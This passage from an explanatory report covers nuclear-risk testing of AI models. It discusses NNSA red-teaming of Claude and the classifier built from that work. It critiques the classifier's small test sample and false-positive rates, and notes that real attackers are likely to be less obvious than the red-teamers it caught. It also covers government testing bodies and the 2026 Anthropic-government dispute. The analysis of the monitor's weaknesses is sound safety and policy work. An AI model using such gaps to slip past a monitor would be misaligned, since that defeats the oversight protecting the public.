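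How easily lawmakers can correct the list of covered risks varies. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. This requirement doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the recommended updates also need the legislature's approval. Anthropic's federal proposal has a similar weakness. Anthropic expects that the covered risks may need to change, but the annual review it recommends is of the criteria for covered developers, not the risks.

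In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of Europe's safety chapter asked the European Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in rare cases. New York gives its regulator the widest remit of the three. The regulator can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act, including the list of weapons, in its annual report, but the first report isn't due until 2028.

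## Why nuclear testing runs through the national laboratories

The EU's code and the two state laws all expect large developers to consider nuclear weapons, but the US Atomic Energy Act limits how much a company can find out on its own. The Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, sets apart a category of information called Restricted Data. This covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and the production of fissile material, except for whatever the government has declassified.

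Unlike most American secrets, which an official has decided to classify, Restricted Data is secret as soon as it exists, a principle that lawyers call "born secret". The government has argued that this applies even to information a private citizen works out from public sources. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer said he had used no classified documents. The government dropped the case that September, after similar material had appeared elsewhere, so the higher courts never ruled on the principle.

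The same question applies to language models, which learn mostly from public text but might combine scattered facts into something the government would treat as Restricted Data. Few people at an AI company would recognise such material if a model produced it.

### Verdicts without reasons

The people who would recognise classified nuclear weapons information in an AI model's output hold security clearances. Many of them work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) or at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three national laboratories that design nuclear weapons and their components. Their duty of secrecy continues after they leave, so an AI company can't simply hire a retired weapons designer to do the testing.

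Secrecy also limits what such people can report. Suppose a model describes a process in five steps and a weapons scientist sees that the third is wrong. Telling the company would reveal something about the correct version. A bare verdict, such as "concerning" or "not concerning", is safer, but the company then has to trust a judgement it can't check, and its engineers get little guidance on what to fix.

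A study of uplift in weapon design would be harder still. Amazon's volunteers planned only the theft and smuggling of nuclear material. If they had also designed a weapon, with a great deal of help from the model, people without clearances might have written down Restricted Data. Researchers could avoid this by using only cleared participants, but people with nuclear weapons clearances are rarely novices.

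These obstacles mostly concern weapon design, so developers need the laboratories for only part of the nuclear and radiological category.

### Biologists outside government

Biology is much easier for a company to test because universities, hospitals and drug companies employ many of the people who understand it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, describes tests with several groups of experts. Specialists in biological defence, including a panel from the consultancy Deloitte, tried to get dangerous help from the model. In one trial, five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models, developed catastrophic scenarios. In a trial on new chemical agents, seven PhD chemists could use the model and three had only the internet, and outside experts graded their work.

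Anthropic could also publish much of what these people found in enough detail for readers to assess it and engineers to act on it. The chemistry testers, for example, reported that the model made arithmetic errors and stated invented quantities as confidently as ones it had looked up.

The difference is one of degree, since governments also keep some secrets about biological weapons and Anthropic leaves dangerous details out of its reports. But a good virologist can usually tell whether an answer about a virus is right, and can explain why to a colleague who has no clearance.

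### From red-teaming to a classifier

Anthropic and the NNSA began working together in April 2024, about six months after Executive Order 14110 gave the Energy Department a role in testing AI models. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that NNSA staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. They worked in a top-secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare the model for government use.

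Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios that national security required testing whether AI could produce outputs that posed "nuclear or radiological risks". Anthropic's system cards also describe the partnership as covering both kinds of risk, but its announcement of the classifier concerns only nuclear weapons.

The red-teaming lasted about a year. The next stage was to turn what the testers had learned into a safeguard that people without clearances could build and run. Anthropic describes the process in its announcement:

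1. The NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of classification that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.
2. Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier, which labels a conversation as concerning or benign much as a spam filter sorts email.
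3. Starting from example prompts that the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign, and ran the classifier on them.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then made changes, and the two repeated the cycle.
5. Anthropic began running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's real traffic.

The artificial prompts let both sides protect confidential information. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* cites a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic generated more than 300 of them to avoid using its customers' conversations. The NNSA didn't have to share the reasoning behind its indicators.

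The classifier detects what a conversation is about and perhaps what the user wants. It doesn't measure whether Claude's answer is correct or would help anyone. A perfect classifier could run on a model that knows nothing useful about weapons, so a good score is not evidence for or against uplift.

### What 300 prompts can show

Anthropic announced the results in August 2025. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, and 96.2 per cent of all its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first described the 5.2 per cent error rate as the share of harmless conversations that the classifier had called harmful. Axios corrected the story to say that the figure referred to harmful prompts the classifier had missed.

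Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts of each kind it used, but the three percentages give a good estimate. If *p* is the share of prompts that were concerning, the overall accuracy is

0.948 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 0.962

which gives *p* = 0.038 ÷ 0.052, or about 73 per cent. With 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning and 80 benign. The classifier missed 11 or so of the first group.

The classifier made no errors on 80 benign prompts, which is a good result but a small sample. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of benign prompts would still have about a 5 per cent chance of making no errors on 80 of them (0.963⁸⁰ ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the test therefore can't rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 3.7 per cent.

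Such a rate could matter a lot, because almost everyone uses Claude for harmless things. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is concerning (an invented figure). Ten million conversations would then include 100 concerning ones, and the classifier would catch about 95 of them. The table shows how many harmless conversations it would also flag.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real |
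|---|---|---|
| 3.7% of all harmless conversations | 370,000 | About 1 in 3,900 |
| 0.1% of all harmless conversations | 10,000 | About 1 in 106 |
| 3.7%, but only where the subject is nuclear (1 conversation in 1,000) | 366 | About 1 in 5 |
| Zero | 0 | All |

The first row is too pessimistic because the benign test prompts were presumably about subjects such as reactors and radiotherapy, which are the hardest to tell apart from weapons. Someone asking for a soup recipe is very unlikely to set off a nuclear classifier. The third row is closer to how the system probably works, and a small team could read its 461 conversations.

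On the assumptions in the third row, at least half of the flags would be correct if the false-positive rate on nuclear subjects were below about 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate was that low, Anthropic would have needed to test about 310 benign prompts without an error, roughly four times as many as it seems to have used. The test had nearly three concerning prompts for each benign one, so it was better suited to measuring missed threats than false alarms. Even so, with about 220 concerning prompts, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 91 to 97 per cent.

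All of these figures also depend on real conversations resembling the artificial ones, and Anthropic acknowledges that they don't entirely. Its test prompts were clear examples of harmful or harmless exchanges, while the real traffic was "more complex and surprising".

### False flags from the news

When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged real conversations in which people were only discussing those events with Claude. Anthropic's second step, called hierarchical summarisation, reviews flagged conversations together. With that extra context, the system correctly identified them as discussions of current affairs.

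Having two steps is useful because a single question about a country's enrichment programme may look suspicious alone but different next to many similar questions from the same week. The second step could also clear a dangerous conversation by mistake, and Anthropic gives no error rate for it. Anthropic also doesn't report how many conversations the classifier flagged or how many of those flags were false, which would be more informative than the scores on artificial prompts.

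In Anthropic's one example of a correct detection, the classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who were testing Claude and didn't know about the classifier. This shows that it works on live traffic, but is weaker evidence that it would catch real attackers, who have reasons to be less obvious than red-teamers.

Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and its spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. Another company could reuse the indicators and method without a year of classified testing, but it would learn nothing from them about its own model's abilities.

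### Khlaaf's objection

Gault (2025), in the WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan*, asked whether the scheme would work. Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. According to the institute's page on the article, she considered Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "both a magic trick and security theater". She argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, and that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

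The argument assumes that a model can't go much beyond what it has read and that the danger comes from classified information. The second assumption is doubtful. If Wier and Bunn are right, a capable group that already had the material might build a crude device from public information, and a model could help by organising this information well, without knowing anything classified.

The evidence on Khlaaf's first premise is mixed. In the tests of Claude Mythos 5, chemistry specialists found that the model had difficulty producing new approaches beyond the published literature on threats unless they prompted it in special ways, which supports the premise. But in an exercise on a crop disease, in which every team had the model, two of the three teams with general microbiologists did better than all three teams with specialists in plant disease. Graders estimated that the teams' plans would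 have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams finished in 16 hours. These results suggest that the model can make up for missing specialists, which takes more than repeating published material. However, plant biology has an enormous open literature and nuclear weapon design does not, so the premise is probably stronger in the nuclear field than in most others.

Anthropic's case for the classifier is largely about future models. In its announcement, the company argues that as models become more capable, developers need to keep checking whether the models can pass on dangerous technical knowledge. Safeguards take time to build, and a safeguard that one model doesn't need may be useful for a later model. Detecting attempts to get help with a nuclear weapon may also be useful, even if Claude can't provide any.

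The charge of "security theater" is harder to answer. Anthropic could refute it by showing that NNSA testers had obtained something dangerous from an unprotected model, but it can't publish such a result. It also couldn't easily prove that the testers had found nothing.

### The government's other testers

The Commerce Department also tests models, through a small institute with no nuclear weapons scientists of its own. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that, according to its parent agency, NIST, gave it access to major new models before and after their release. That November the institute set up a taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security, known as TRAINS, to draw on expertise from the rest of the government. The first members included the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Institutes of Health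 and ten of the national laboratories. The taskforce's subjects included nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks and conventional military uses.

The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and kept it as the main point of contact for AI companies. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that CAISI and its British counterpart tested the model before release for potential catastrophic risks in several areas, including "CBRN capabilities".

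The details in the card mostly concern subjects other than nuclear testing. CAISI spent a week giving the model hundreds of cyberattack challenges and found previously unknown software flaws. The card also lists a red-teaming exercise with CAISI among its biological results. The term "CBRN" may cover nuclear tests that neither side wants to describe, but that isn't a safe assumption.

CAISI's testers get good access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave government red-teamers a range of versions of its models, including some with no protections, and let them test safeguards before launch. Testing a model's nuclear knowledge requires unprotected versions, because testers can learn very little about what a model knows if it refuses every question about weapons.

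OpenAI's best-known testing project with a weapons laboratory is about biology. In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study of whether GPT-4o, which could take in images and speech, would help people carry out basic laboratory tasks such as growing cells. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, but the project drew on its bioscience division. Someone who saw only a headline about the project could easily assume it was about nuclear weapons.

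### Laboratories as customers

Other agreements have little to do with testing for weapons risks. The laboratories employ tens of thousands of scientists who want good software, and AI companies want those scientists as users.

In early 2025, laboratory scientists tried Claude on problems from their own research at the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam. Anthropic presented the event as building on its work with the NNSA, but the purpose was to test how useful the model was for science. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had agreed to install one of its reasoning models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for researchers at the three weapons laboratories. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* describes a larger arrangement that offers Claude to about 10,000 people at Livermore for work on subjects including energy, materials science and nuclear deterrence.

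In December 2025, Anthropic and the Energy Department announced a multi-year partnership under the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in science. Anthropic lists energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity as the areas of work. The life sciences work includes early warning of pandemics and detection of biological threats. The nuclear classifier appears only in a list of past projects.

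Among the published agreements, the NNSA's work with Anthropic is the only one that is clearly based on nuclear risk. TRAINS included nuclear risk in a much longer list. The Los Alamos study concerned biology, and the rest are mainly about research and office work. Some of that research is on nuclear subjects, but a Livermore physicist who uses Claude to write simulation code isn't testing whether Claude would help a terrorist.

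Computing for classified work has meanwhile become easier to obtain. In June 2026, the NNSA launched a cloud for information classified as Secret/Restricted Data, again with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026). The cloud could let weapons scientists test models more often, if AI companies supply the models and the NNSA has staff to spare.

### The 2026 dispute

Anthropic's relations with the government broke down early in 2026, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

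Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, cites a Washington Post report that the argument came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack. An NNSA spokesperson told her that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". Taken literally, that included the red-teaming and the classifier, although the statement didn't mention either. Hegseth's order might also have affected the laboratories, because private contractors run them and some also work for the Pentagon.

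In the end the Energy Department kept Claude. A court had paused the phase-out by July, when the department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, discussed its plans in FedScoop's *Energy IT shop not interested in Grok, Perplexity*. "Everybody wants it," she said of Claude. Livermore, Idaho and Pacific Northwest national laboratories were trying it for coding. But the department had learned from the dispute that depending on a single supplier was dangerous. It already offered staff Google's Gemini and was adding OpenAI's models.

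A laboratory that loses access to Claude can use Gemini to write code, but testing Gemini gives almost no information about what nuclear information Claude can provide. Anthropic can't easily find another tester either, because the US government employs or controls nearly everyone in the country who is qualified and cleared to do the work.

Relations stayed erratic over the summer. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that Trump signed an order allowing the government, with developers' agreement, to examine advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Ten days later, the administration told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions within weeks.

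On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government-wide ban on Anthropic and the Pentagon's designation of the company as a risk were unlawful, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). She noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic in "an array of sensitive contexts", which she found hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. A week later, the Commerce Secretary described the company and the government as "in tune", but the next day a senior Pentagon official insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that a second designation, under a different law, was still before an appeals court.

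None of this establishes whether NNSA scientists kept testing new versions of Claude. The Energy Department's continued use of Claude shows that the ban didn't end the relationship, but buying a coding assistant is a separate decision from running a classified red-teaming programme. Whether testing continued matters because the two models that Axios named as subjects date from 2024, and Anthropic's own chemical and biological tests show much stronger abilities since then.

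### Learning from results that stay secret

Outsiders know roughly when the testing began, who did it and which two models were tested first. They also know that the NNSA and Anthropic decided afterwards to build a classifier. That decision is only weak evidence about what the tests found, because a cautious company would probably have built the classifier even if the results had been reassuring. Building it would take little effort, and the next model might give different results.

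Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, assesses four kinds of catastrophic risk, none of them nuclear. Two concern chemical and biological weapons and take up about 24 pages. The other two are sabotage by AI models and automated research. As with the company's thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic considers the nuclear risk low or has left the subject to the government.

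The NNSA could publish a one-word verdict on each model without revealing how a weapon works, but announcing that a model gives useful help would advertise it to anyone seeking that help. If the agency published only reassuring results, people could infer that any model it left out had done badly. It would need a fixed rule, such as publishing every verdict a set time after the developer has put safeguards in place. Amazon similarly disclosed its radiological result along with the measures it had taken in response.

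Facts about the procedure are much less sensitive. The NNSA and Anthropic could reveal which models the experts tested, how many experts took part and for how long, and whether they tested a version without safeguards. They could also say whether the experts compared the model with a search engine, and whether a bad result would delay a release. With that information, outsiders could at least tell a serious programme from a token one.

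The Energy Department's independence as a tester is also in question, because it pays to use Claude and belongs to an administration that has fought Anthropic in court. Being a customer could make the department reluctant to find problems, while the legal fight could make it too eager to find them. Nobody has shown that either pressure affected the nuclear testing, but the public can't check because the results are secret. Members of Congress and government auditors with the right clearances can check, and they could report whether the testing is regular and thorough without revealing Claude's answers.
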